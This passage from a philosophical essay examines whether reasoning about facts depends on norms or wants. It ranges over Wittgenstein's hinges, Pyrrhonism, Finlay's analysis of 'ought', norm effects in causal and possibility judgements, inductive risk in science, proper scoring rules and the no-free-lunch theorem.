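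Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. A historian who doubts the date of a battle takes it for granted that the earth existed long before she was born. If she doubted that too, no document could settle the date. Worley treats hinges as an example of particularism, but Wittgenstein, unlike Moore, thought it was odd to say that Moore *knew* he had a hand, because people normally claim to know something when they could give grounds for it. Children usually pick up hinges along with everything else they learn, rather than choosing them, and often nobody states them.

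The historian's wish to date the battle would explain only why she has to hold something fixed, not why she holds fixed a particular age for the earth. She could not date the battle by holding it fixed that the earth is a week old. So the comparison with the door supports the objection less than it may seem to, even though Wittgenstein's sentence about the door starts with "If I want".

People can also abandon a hinge. Wittgenstein treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon, and his notes were published in the year Apollo 11 landed there. The astronauts went because people wanted to reach the moon, but the old certainty was abandoned because they got there.

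### Living by appearances

The Pyrrhonists, the sceptics whose outlook Sextus describes, went further and claimed to live without holding beliefs. For every argument they looked for an equally convincing one on the other side. For instance, the same tower looks round from a distance and square from close by. When they could not decide such questions, they suspended judgement and, to their surprise, found themselves calm. Sextus compares them to the painter Apelles, who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, flung his sponge at the picture and produced the foam by accident.

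Ancient critics replied that nobody could live like that. Even eating, or leaving a room without walking into the wall, seems to involve beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* raises the worry that giving up all belief would be "a kind of cognitive suicide". Sextus answered that sceptics follow appearances. They use their natural capacities to perceive and think, eat when hunger drives them, keep their community's customs and practise the trades they have learned. They grant that honey tastes sweet to them but leave open whether it is sweet in itself.

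Scholars still disagree about whether this is a life without belief. Myles Burnyeat argued in 1980 that the sceptics meant it to be one. On his reading, a sceptic who assents to an appearance only acknowledges that things look that way at the moment, whereas a belief is a claim about how the world is. He also doubted that someone without beliefs could be calm, because to stop worrying about a question, the sceptic would have to be satisfied that no answer was coming, and that would be a belief.

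Frede, in *The Skeptic's Beliefs*, had already rejected this kind of reading in 1979. He thought Sextus's sceptic gives up only beliefs that depend on reasoned grounds. The sceptic may believe that it is day because it looks like day, but not because they have calculated the position of the sun. Gail Fine and Casey Perin hold a middle position, that sceptics have beliefs, but only about how things appear to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) gives one reason to prefer Frede's reading. Sextus borrowed his terms from the Stoics, for whom assenting to the impression that it is day meant believing that it is day.

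If Burnyeat is right, the Pyrrhonists are a poor model for the fourth view, because they have no beliefs to hold without a ground, and it is doubtful that they could cross a road. If Frede is right, they believe things much as the woman believes what she does about her eggs, because of how things look and for no further reason. That life seems possible but narrow, since such a Pyrrhonist could not weigh up the shelter records from the Homebase trial and conclude that the programme had worked.

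Sextus also describes something close to Wentworth's exercise. Sceptics still feel cold and thirsty, and still want water, but they drop the belief that these states are bad by nature, and he reports that they suffer less as a result. One might object that their outlook then rests on a want, since they took up philosophy in the hope of becoming calm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Svavarsson's (2024) distinction between the aim of an investigation and the investigator's motive for undertaking it. An investigation can aim at the truth even if the motive is peace of mind. The hope of becoming calm may explain why a sceptic compares arguments about the tower, but it doesn't determine whether those arguments balance.

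### Can the chain end in "I want"?

Anyone who keeps asking "why do you believe that?" will get a repeated answer, no answer or an endless series of answers. The reader who objected to Wentworth needs the series to end in a want, but Sextus's reply to bare assumptions applies here too: someone else can just as easily assume the opposite. If a thirsty man could establish that there is water in the next valley by saying he wants there to be, a developer who hopes to build there could establish that there is none in the same way.

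Chisholm did not think that a preference could end the chain either. In his theory, evidence can make one state of mind objectively preferable to another, and anyone who prefers the worse one is mistaken. He wrote that the theory of evidence, like ethics, presupposes "an objective right and wrong". The best-known modern treatment of the problem therefore supports the view that reasoning contains an "ought" much more than the view that it contains a want. But Chisholm also quoted Spinoza's remark that in order to know, one need not know that one knows. On that view, the "right and wrong" belongs to the theory that evaluates beliefs, and Moore could know that he had a hand without having the theory.

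"I want" can still be a good final answer to why someone is doing something. If the apprentice asks the carpenter why she is measuring the board, she can say that she wants the shelf to fit. But if he asks why she thinks the board is three feet long, she will measure it again.

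## Can every "should" be translated without loss?

Wentworth's rule allows "should" to be replaced with a fact, a consequence or a preference. The objection relies on the claim that such a translation always loses something. Philosophers have worked out one translation in enough detail to test that claim on particular sentences.

### "Ought" as a kind of "probably"

The translation starts from a use of "ought" that puzzles nobody. "It ought to rain tomorrow" doesn't mean that the rain has a duty, only that rain is more likely than a dry day. Stephen Finlay, in *Oughts and ends* (2008), argues that "ought" always has this meaning, and that advice merely adds an end, by which he means some possible outcome. His definition comes to this:

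"In order that *e*, it ought to be that *p*" means that, given the circumstances and given that *e* comes about, *p* is more likely than any relevant alternative.

Take "you ought to move the rook", said over a chessboard. The unspoken end is that you win. Suppose that moving the rook gives you a 60% chance of winning, and the only other sensible move, with a pawn, gives you 20%. The definition looks back to front, because it concerns the probability of the move given the win, while an adviser cares about the probability of the win given the move. Finlay answers that advisers ignore what the player is inclined to do, so they start by treating the two moves as equally likely. Then

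P(rook | win) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

The best move for winning is therefore also the likeliest move, given a win.

Here the translation seems to lose nothing. It also works for Papineau's chess player, whose opponent would be badly upset to lose. To win, the player ought to move the rook, and to spare her opponent, she ought not to. These statements are compatible, just as a child can be tall for a nine-year-old and short for an adult. For Finlay, the end is part of the advice, and the advice is true or false whatever the researcher wants. The translation therefore also survives Broome's objection that "you ought to randomise" doesn't follow from wanting to know a programme's effect.

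"Sarah ought to keep her promise" is harder to translate. The end might be that people can rely on her. But if she made the promise to a dying man and nobody else knows of it, many people would say she still ought to keep it. If the end is that Sarah does what is right, the translation contains another moral word. If the end is keeping the promise, the sentence becomes "in order to keep her promise, Sarah ought to keep it", which is true but trivial.

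Finlay accepts the triviality, but points out that people say "a fact is a fact" to make a point. On his account, someone who leaves the end unstated talks as if everyone present already cared about it, which puts pressure on anyone who doesn't. A review of his later book, *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), gives the example of a man kicking a photocopier who is told that to make it scan, he has to log in first. The sentence states how the machine works, and the speaker uses it to recommend logging in.

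Matthew Chrisman, in another review of *Confusion of Tongues*, thinks the trivial reading has unacceptable consequences. It implies that a man ought to count blades of grass for its own sake. It also makes "ought" too much like "must", because the probability of anything, given that it happens, is 1. And a person torn between living morally and living comfortably seems to face a real question, but on this reading both answers are trivially correct. Chrisman suggests that Finlay could say that people who disagree over such sentences differ in their preferences, not their beliefs.

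That is probably the best reply available, but anyone who gives it concedes that the translated sentence isn't what they were arguing about. Words that Wentworth allows can restore some of the missing meaning, as in "I want Sarah to keep her promise, and I'll think less of her if she doesn't". But most people who say she ought to keep it think that would still be true if they stopped caring. No statement about their preferences captures that thought, whether or not the thought is true.

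Finlay suggests reading "you should believe the evidence" as relative to the end of having beliefs that are as comprehensive and correct as possible. This reading fits the case of Kelly, who didn't want to know how the film ended. Relative to that end, he ought to believe his friend, even though he would rather pursue a different end. But the translation gives him no reason to care more about correct beliefs than about enjoying the film. Philosophers who think reasoning contains an "ought" will say that the translation leaves out the important part. Olson would not object to the omission, because he regards fitting the evidence as a standard with no authority over anyone.

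The word "likely" may also conceal a norm. Some philosophers define the probability of something for a person as how confident that person *ought* to be of it. Finlay grants that this would make his analysis circular, but he rejects such definitions as backwards. Chrisman replies that the analysis needs subjective likelihoods as well as physical chances, and he doubts that science has a place for them. In the chess example, the 60% could summarise how often players have won from that position. There is no such record for the fossil evidence about birds and dinosaurs, so it is less certain that "you should believe the evidence" reduces to plain fact.

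In *Defining Normativity* (Finlay 2019), which he calls partly "a mea culpa", Finlay writes that he had paid too little attention to ambiguities in the word "normativity", and so had invited doubts about his claim to have analysed it.

### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding to do it

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore gave a general argument against such translations. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant evening was good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, but it isn't silly. Moore thought any definition of "good" in terms of natural facts would fail in the same way, because one could always sensibly ask whether something that fit the definition was good.

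The argument proves too much if it rules out every definition that people have to think about. Finlay adds that he can't conceive of an act that is more likely than any other to achieve some end, yet isn't what one ought to do for that end. His judgement is convincing when the "ought" comes with an end, but it doesn't help someone who wonders which end to pursue.

Finlay denies that there is any further "ought" to help such a person. He imagines a king, Cepheus, who cares only about his kingdom and his daughter and must sacrifice one of them. On Finlay's view, Cepheus cannot intelligibly ask which he ought to save. He can only ask himself which he is going to save, and Finlay thinks this is a different kind of question.

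Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), separates the same two questions but starts from the opposite side. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends the view that there are truths about what people should do, independent of anyone's mind, and that people know many of them. Clarke-Doane agrees, but argues that such knowledge does not settle what to do. He supposes that in some situation we really ought to kill one person to save five. Another community might have built its practical language around a different property, "ought-twin", and we ought-twin *not* to kill the one person. Someone who knew every fact about both properties would still have to decide which to go by. Saying that we ought to go by "ought" doesn't help, since we also ought-twin to go by "ought-twin".

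One reply is that "ought" picks out the more natural property, in the way that "gold" picks out a more natural kind than "gold or cheese". Clarke-Doane answers with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Two communities apply "tasty" to different foods, and the foods that one of them likes happen to share a chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. Another reply is that knowing what one ought to do just is having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settled" states a fact here, settling has a twin too, and the problem returns. If it expresses a commitment, then the commitment, rather than the knowledge, ends the deliberation.

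It is hard to imagine anyone seriously wondering whether to follow "ought-twin", probably because people care about what they ought to do and not about its twin. That caring is not a further piece of knowledge.

If Clarke-Doane is right, Finlay's translation can't be faulted for failing to settle what to do, because no statement of fact settles that, even one containing "ought". If "I ought to" does settle it, the speaker is using the words to announce a decision and could just as well say "I'll do it". Clarke-Doane suspects that people don't even need to know what they ought to do. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that they can reach him, but not that saving him would be good. This is close to Wentworth's practice. But "I want to save him", taken as a report about oneself, is also a statement of fact, so it doesn't settle what to do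 either.

Clarke-Doane means his argument to cover every kind of "ought", including the epistemic kind, where it seems weaker. After a friend tells Kelly how a film ends, Kelly can still decide whether to see it, but he can hardly decide whether to believe that it ends that way.

### Keeping a word one cannot define

Giving up the word "should" may be risky while its meaning is still in dispute. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, made this point on LessWrong in a discussion of his essay on the word's many uses. He warned that someone who taboos a word before understanding it may replace it with something they never meant, and so close off an inquiry.

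Dai's example was a definition of "should" taken from causal decision theory, which judges acts by their effects. Newcomb's problem shows the danger of such a definition. An open box contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. If "you should" meant "causal decision theory recommends that you", the claim that you should take only the closed box would be false by definition. Yet people who take only that box tend to leave with a million, and some who kept the question open developed rival theories. Dai concluded that he would have to keep using "should" for the foreseeable future.

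One reader thought this unjustified, arguing that a person who can't explain what they mean by "should" has no good reason to think they mean anything coherent. The reader had been about to write "what should I do instead?" but wrote "what happens if I do something else instead?" The reader noticed that the new question was only about consequences and that the old one may not have been, but thought a person has to bet on one or the other.

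Another reader would have been "flabbergasted" to have to replace "should", despite using it dozens of times a day without sounding strange to anyone. This reader imagined a builder, Bob, asking another builder, Jill, for the hammer that has a black handle. She passes it to him. Neither could define "has", but it would be odd to conclude that they don't understand each other. The two readers eventually agreed that failure to define a word is some evidence of confusion. The second thought it was strong evidence when the word was a technical term like "utility function", but not when it was an everyday word.

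Everyday success in using a word is weaker evidence of a clear meaning for "should" than for "has". Bob and Jill can settle a disagreement about which hammer has a black handle by looking, but people can agree on every detail of the Homebase trial and still disagree about whether the city should have run it. Dai's warning still applies to anyone who treats a first translation as final. It mostly doesn't apply to Wentworth's exercise, because he doesn't do it all the time, and a person who still has the old word can notice when the new one leaves something out.

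### Words that describe and condemn at once

Some words are harder to replace because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call these words, such as "cruel" and "brave", thick, and call words like "good" and "right" thin because they evaluate something without revealing much about it. "Healthy", which Wentworth also bans, is a mild example of a thick word. A doctor can replace the description in "you have a healthy heart" with figures for pulse and blood pressure, and the patient can replace the evaluation by saying that she wants to go on living.

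"Cruel" is hard to translate into purely descriptive terms. If it meant "causes suffering knowingly", dentists would be cruel. "Causes suffering needlessly" excludes them, but deciding what is needed partly means judging what is worth a person's pain. John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that there may be no way to pick out the descriptive part alone. An outsider who didn't understand why a community condemns cruelty might learn a long list of cruel acts and still be unable to predict which new ones its members would call cruel, because the acts might have nothing in common apart from the evaluation.

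Simon Blackburn replied that a reaction can be distinct from a description even if the things that provoke it have nothing else in common. People find all sorts of unrelated things funny, but that doesn't show that laughing at a joke is a way of perceiving some special feature of it. An outsider can also learn what a community objects to without sharing the objection, as an atheist can learn to predict what believers will call blasphemous. The atheist then knows a fact about believers, and Wentworth lets a forecaster use facts of this kind, such as the fact that voters think a tax is unfair.

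McDowell could say that this outsider has had to imagine the community's point of view, and so hasn't managed with description alone. But the outsider can imagine that point of view without holding it. So "what these people call cruel" can replace "cruel" for predicting what people will say or do. It works poorly for condemning an act, because someone who condemns an act isn't reporting what the community calls it.

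### Who caused the problem?

"Cruel" looks like a moral word, but experiments suggest that norms also affect how people use words that look purely factual. In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), Knobe and Fraser gave people a story about a receptionist in a university department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them anyway, despite her reminders. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

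Participants tended to agree that Professor Smith caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did. Each had taken one pen, and people in both jobs usually took pens, so the relevant difference was that only the professor broke a rule.

In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Joshua Knobe considers two explanations for such results. Either people judge causes with an entirely non-moral capacity and something else distorts its output, or moral considerations are part of the capacity itself. He favours the second. According to one version of it, every event has countless causes, including the receptionist's birth, so people have to select among them. They tend to select whatever departs from a norm, as when they blame a crash on the car that ran a red light rather than the one that went through a green light.

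The main explanation of the first type is that people are annoyed with the professor and exaggerate his causal role to justify blaming him. Alicke, Rose and Bloom defended a view of this kind in *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control* (2011), though an attempt to replicate their study failed in 2018. The view may still be right, since people also exaggerate the causal role of someone who breaks a silly rule, and such a rule hardly helps to explain what happened.

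The question "Who caused the problem?" may also be ambiguous, since it can mean "whose action contributed to it?" or "who is answerable for it?". Samland and Waldmann (2016) reported five experiments that favoured this explanation over two rivals. They found that judgements about accountability accounted for the effect of norms and also depended on whether the person knew the rule and acted intentionally. *Poisoned babies, shot fathers, and ruined experiments* describes a related view, that the everyday word "cause" is itself thick, with a meaning close to "is responsible for".

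Whichever explanation is right, tabooing "cause" makes the disagreement disappear. If the professor had left his pen, there would have been a pen for the message, and there would also have been one if the assistant had left hers. Anyone can accept both statements without an opinion about who should take pens. When people have only the word "caused" to use, the norm affects which of the two facts they mention, but neither fact depends on the norm.

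### What hurried people call impossible

Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) found a similar effect with the word "possible". In one of their stories, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. Participants judged whether it was possible for him to hail a taxi, mend the car by banging on it, teleport, sneak onto public transport without paying, or sell his car in exchange for a lift. The stories included 144 such events in all, some ordinary and others improbable, physically impossible, immoral or irrational. Half the participants had to answer within a second and a half, and the other half had time to think.

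The hurried group called immoral acts impossible much more often. Phillips describes the results in his own account for TheScienceBreaker, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. He puts the figure for immoral and irrational acts at almost 40% under time pressure and says that people who reflected rarely called them impossible. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives somewhat different figures for immoral acts, with a quarter judged impossible when people had time to think and up to half when they didn't. Time pressure made no real difference for ordinary acts such as taking a taxi.

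The wording could explain this result too. "You can't park there" usually means that parking is forbidden, and a hurried participant might take "possible" to mean "permitted". Phillips (2017) reports the same pattern for "could", "might" and "may", but those words are just as ambiguous. Studies of children provide better evidence. Shtulman and Phillips (2018) asked 74 children and 78 adults whether events would require magic, a question that is hard to mistake for one about rules. Young children still failed to separate immoral events clearly from impossible ones. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (2025) found that children gave much the same answers whether they were asked what could happen or what had happened, although they were somewhat more likely to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that anyone ever had.

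Time pressure might also make people give more socially desirable answers. *Rushing to appear virtuous* tested this idea, and a similar experiment with 1,500 Americans found the effect. Participants may therefore have called theft impossible because that seemed the respectable answer. This is a serious alternative explanation for the adult results, but it doesn't easily explain why participants also rejected irrational acts, since a bad deal on a car carries little shame.

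Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the basic finding in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. They found that the effect varied with how wrong the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. The effect did not follow the rules of war, which allow soldiers to kill combatants but not civilians, in the way they had expected.

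These experiments show that norms are common in thinking about facts, but hardly that thinking needs them. Most participants who had time to reflect agreed that Josh could sneak onto a bus, so they could presumably think about what was possible without a norm determining their answer. But time to reflect does not always remove the influence of norms. Phillips found that when people judge whether someone was *forced* to do something, they rely on their quick sense of what was possible rather than their considered view. Wentworth took up his exercise to catch this kind of slip.

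A defender of the objection could say that thought needs a filter because nobody can consider every possibility, and that norms provide one. Phillips and Cushman do think the habit is useful for this reason. Josh needs to narrow his options, and his wish to catch the flight helps him do so, since it rules out sitting down to count the passing cars. It doesn't rule out hijacking one of them, and his morals may save him some time by excluding that option. But a detective who finds an abandoned car at the junction, and wants to know how its owner got to the airport, will do better to consider hijacking.

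## Does drawing a conclusion from evidence take a value judgement?

Once the detective has thought of hijacking, he has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Wentworth's exercise ought to catch the word "enough", because evidence can only be strong enough for some purpose. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists face the same decision whenever they accept a hypothesis, and that it requires a value judgement.

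Others had already argued that science involves values because scientists choose what to study and bring their prejudices to the laboratory. Rudner found these arguments weak, since choosing a problem is no part of solving it. He argued instead that the reasoning itself involves values. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that it is probable enough, and how probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison, and much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic test, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

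A little algebra turns this into an exact rule. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*).

Suppose the ice on a lake has a 70% chance of bearing a person's weight. A skater assigns a loss of 9 to falling in and a loss of 1 to missing an afternoon's skating. Her threshold for accepting the hypothesis that the ice will hold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9, so she rejects it and stays ashore. A rescuer in a dry suit has to reach a child on the far side before dark. He assigns a loss of 1 to falling in and a loss of 9 to staying ashore when the ice would have held. His threshold is 0.1, so he accepts the hypothesis and goes. They have the same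 evidence and both put the probability at 0.7, but their losses set different thresholds for acting on it.

### Reporting 0.7 and accepting nothing

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this fact to argue against Rudner. The sentence "this vaccine contains no live polio virus" leaves open whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. A probability that is high enough for a vet may be too low for a doctor, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both will serve one of them badly. The problem is worse for a law of physics, because people rely on it for countless purposes. Jeffrey concluded that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. Scientists can report the probability and let the doctor and the vet, or the skater and the rescuer, apply their own thresholds.

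Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.7, and has therefore made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this objection among the strongest against his own view. He also admitted that the view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it bore no resemblance to ordinary science. Textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a probability.

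Rudner's answer is probably wrong as a claim about thinking. If being 70% confident required accepting that one was 70% confident, that acceptance would require another, and so on, as in Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, and nobody could be confident of anything. A person can just be in a state that would lead her to bet at certain odds. But publishing "0.7" is an action, and it can be reckless when the evidence is thin. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for this public setting, partly by considering how advisers have to report their results. An adviser who can say only "likely" or "very likely" must round her estimate, and she may reasonably round it differently when lives depend on it.

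The COMPAS program, used by some American courts, works roughly as Jeffrey recommended. It gives judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend and leaves bail and sentencing decisions to them. But Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, cites research suggesting that such scores influence the rulings. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. The makers of a score can foresee harms like this and have a moral reason to consider them before releasing it. That reason concerns what to do with the score and isn't evidence about whether a particular defendant will reoffend.

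### Dioxins, and how far a scientist can hedge

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 under the name "inductive risk", meaning the risk of error in going beyond the evidence. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Toxicologists had to choose a level of statistical significance, a reading of ambiguous data, and either a model with a safe dose or one in which any dose carries some risk. Underestimating the danger would expose people to a poison, while overestimating it would shut down useful industries for nothing. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas rejects the idea that moral and political values should have no part in such choices. She argues that because people act on what scientists tell them, scientists have the same responsibility as anyone else to consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong.

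Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) replied that the toxicologists could have avoided the choices by running the calculation with both models, varying the significance level and reporting the whole range of results. They could also have made conditional statements, such as "if there is a safe dose, it is about this high". Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require them to put a probability on everything.

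Douglas had already considered such hedging and thought it only moved the value judgement to another step. A statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, and she thinks that deciding the remaining doubt is too small to matter is a moral decision. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, adds that hedging sacrifices precision. A report that dioxins cause "between no cancers and a great many" avoids error but doesn't help a minister. How much precision to give up to avoid error depends on what people need the report for.

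Most specialists now side with Douglas. Brown describes a near consensus that value-free science is untenable even as an ideal, and treats her argument as the one that defenders of value-free science have to defeat. But Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that nobody has refuted Jeffrey, partly because working scientists seldom consider uncertainty about their uncertainty. Brown replies that they seldom hedge in the way Henschen recommends either. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey using theories of rational belief, and Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend value-freedom as an ideal for a whole community that controls its errors over the long run.

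Much of this dispute is about scientists' duties, and Douglas could be right about those without showing that beliefs rest on values. In a related criticism, De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2016) argue in *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* that the inductive risk argument rests on an assumption its opponents also make, that moral and political values have no proper role in determining what the evidence is. Dressel (2022) concludes in *Inductive risk* that an ideal reasoner who revises probabilities perfectly need not make value judgements, though perhaps it sometimes should.

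Actual reasoners have a harder time. If one dioxin model gives a probability of 0.6, the other gives 0.8, and a toxicologist reports 0.7, she has already weighed the models against each other. Brown points out that real studies involve far too many such choices for anyone to leave them all to the minister. So it matters what makes one number better than another.

### Paying for inaccuracy

Many philosophers answer that the better number is the more accurate one. Imagine a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely and has to write down a number *q* between 0 and 1. At the end of the day she pays a penalty that depends on how far *q* was from the truth, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. If the penalty is the square of the distance, she expects to pay

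0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²,

which is smallest when *q* is 0.7. If the penalty is the distance itself, she expects to pay

0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*,

which keeps falling until *q* reaches 1.

| Number she reports | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Squared error rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability she believes, while absolute error rewards her for exaggerating it. Statisticians call a score "proper" if an honest report always has the lowest expected penalty.

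The choice of score also affects an argument for the rules of probability. Richard Pettigrew developed this argument in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016). Suppose someone is 70% confident that it will rain and also 70% confident that it won't. Whatever the weather, their two squared errors add up to 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Someone who is 50% confident of each has a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the first person is certain to be less accurate. But under absolute error both people's errors total exactly 1, so the argument fails.

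Anyone who rejects absolute error because it rewards exaggeration is assuming that honest probabilities are best, which is what the appeal to accuracy was meant to establish. Sterkenburg notes in *Values in Machine Learning* that critics have made this point. They hold that choosing a measure of accuracy is a pragmatic decision that philosophers who start from accuracy cannot avoid.

A better defence of squared error uses Rudner's thresholds. Suppose many people use the forecast, and each prepares for rain if the forecast probability is above their own threshold *t*, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. A person with threshold *t* loses *t* by preparing for rain that doesn't come and 1 − *t* by not preparing for rain that does, because with those losses preparing is the better choice only when the probability of rain is above *t*. If the forecaster reports *q*, everyone whose threshold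 is below *q* prepares. On a dry day those people lose, and the average loss over all users is *q*² ÷ 2. On a wet day the people who did not prepare lose, and the average is (1 − *q*)² ÷ 2. These averages are half the squared errors.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scores in general are averages of this kind, with different weights on each threshold. Choosing between them therefore means judging whose decisions matter more, and the choice can change who counts as the better forecaster. Suppose it rains on each of ten days. One forecaster says 0.6 every day, while another says 0.999 on nine days and 0.001 on the tenth. By squared error, the second is better, with an average penalty of 0.10 against 0.16. The logarithmic score, another proper score, penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily. By that score, the first is better, with an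 average penalty of 0.51 against 0.69.

This supports Jeffrey more than Rudner, although it looks like a win for Rudner. Under any proper score, a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely can't expect to do better than by reporting 0.7, because that number leads each user to the best decision given that user's own losses from each kind of mistake. If she reported 1 to score well on absolute error, someone who prepares only when the chance of rain is at least 90% would prepare when it would have been better not to. She doesn't have to know whose losses matter, but she does need some reason to give people a number they can use, and that reason may well be something she wants.

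Besides, she could not have got the 0.7 from any score, because she needed it to calculate her expected penalty and work out what to report. Perhaps she got it from past weather, with rain on 70 of the last 100 days that began like this one.

### James's two aims

A person who believes something outright, instead of giving it a probability, faces a trade-off even if nobody ever acts on the belief. William James pointed out in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that the aims of gaining truth and avoiding error can conflict. Someone could avoid all error by believing nothing, or gain every truth by believing everything. James was arguing against W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought the balance a person strikes between the two aims expresses their passions, and that Clifford's expressed a fear of being duped.

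Let *T* be how good it is to believe a truth and *F* how bad it is to believe a falsehood, and let suspending judgement have a value of zero. Believing a hypothesis is better than suspending judgement when *p*, the probability that it is true, is greater than *F* ÷ (*T* + *F*). Rudner's threshold has the same form but is based on practical harms, such as poisoning patients. If *T* and *F* are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, and a person who finds a hypothesis 70% likely will believe it. If *T* stays at 1 and *F* is 4, the threshold is 0.8, and the same person will suspend judgement.

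Jeffrey's reply seems to work here too, since someone who stays at 0.7 doesn't have to choose. But Pettigrew argues in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) that the trade-off still arises in choosing priors, or starting probabilities. With a prior of 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 whether the hypothesis is true or false. With a prior of 0.7, it is 0.09 if the hypothesis is true and 0.49 if it is false. A cautious person will prefer 0.5, and a bolder one may prefer 0.7. One simple rule gives the best outcome weight *w* and the worst outcome weight 1 − *w*. Under that rule, a person whose *w* is 0.7 does best to start at 0.7 or 0.3. Pettigrew concludes that rational people can start from different probabilities, and so hold different beliefs on the same evidence, because their attitudes to the risk of being wrong differ.

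The differences can last for a while. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.3, and both see evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the first should move to about 0.90 and the second to about 0.63. After five independent pieces of evidence that strong, both should be above 0.99. Attitudes to risk therefore matter most where evidence is scarce, and Brown observes that much of the science governments rely on is done under such conditions.

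Pettigrew's argument supports the objection to Wentworth more than Rudner's does, because here an attitude affects the belief and not just what someone does with it. But it is odd to call this attitude a want, since it does not favour the answer the person hopes for and gives the bold person no reason to start at 0.7 rather than 0.3. Jeffrey had also criticised decision rules that look only at the worst case or only at the best, complaining that using them means treating nature as if it were sensitive to human likes and dislikes. In practice, hardly anyone starts from nothing. The skater knows how cold the week has been and has some idea how fast ice thickens, and she relies on that before she has tested this lake.

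### Two berries nobody has tasted

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that every learner has to rely on something of the kind. In general, a no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that no method succeeds without assumptions that the data do not supply. Wolpert's concerns prediction. (The result that Wentworth's reader cited is a relative of it, about inferring what agents want.)

Suppose a walker has eaten a dozen red berries from a hedge and all were sweet. Two red berries are left, and each is either sweet or sour, so there are four possibilities. The table shows how many berries each of three predictions would get right.

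| The two berries | Predict both sweet | Predict first sweet, second sour | Predict both sour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sweet | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First sweet, second sour | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First sour, second sweet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both sour | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The remaining prediction, that the first berry is sour and the second sweet, also gets one right on average. The dozen sweet berries make no difference, because all four possibilities fit them equally well. On this average, Yudkowsky's beings who expect every pattern to reverse do as well as anyone else, and so does a person who tosses a coin. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, point out that a preference for simple hypotheses does no better.

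But Sterkenburg objects that the average begs the question by giving the four possibilities equal weight. Treating them as equally likely, whatever the walker has tasted, assumes that the berries she has eaten are no evidence about the others. Suppose that after a dozen sweet ones she gives "both sweet" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other possibilities 0.2. She can then expect 1.2 correct answers if she predicts two sweet berries and 0.8 if she predicts two sour ones.

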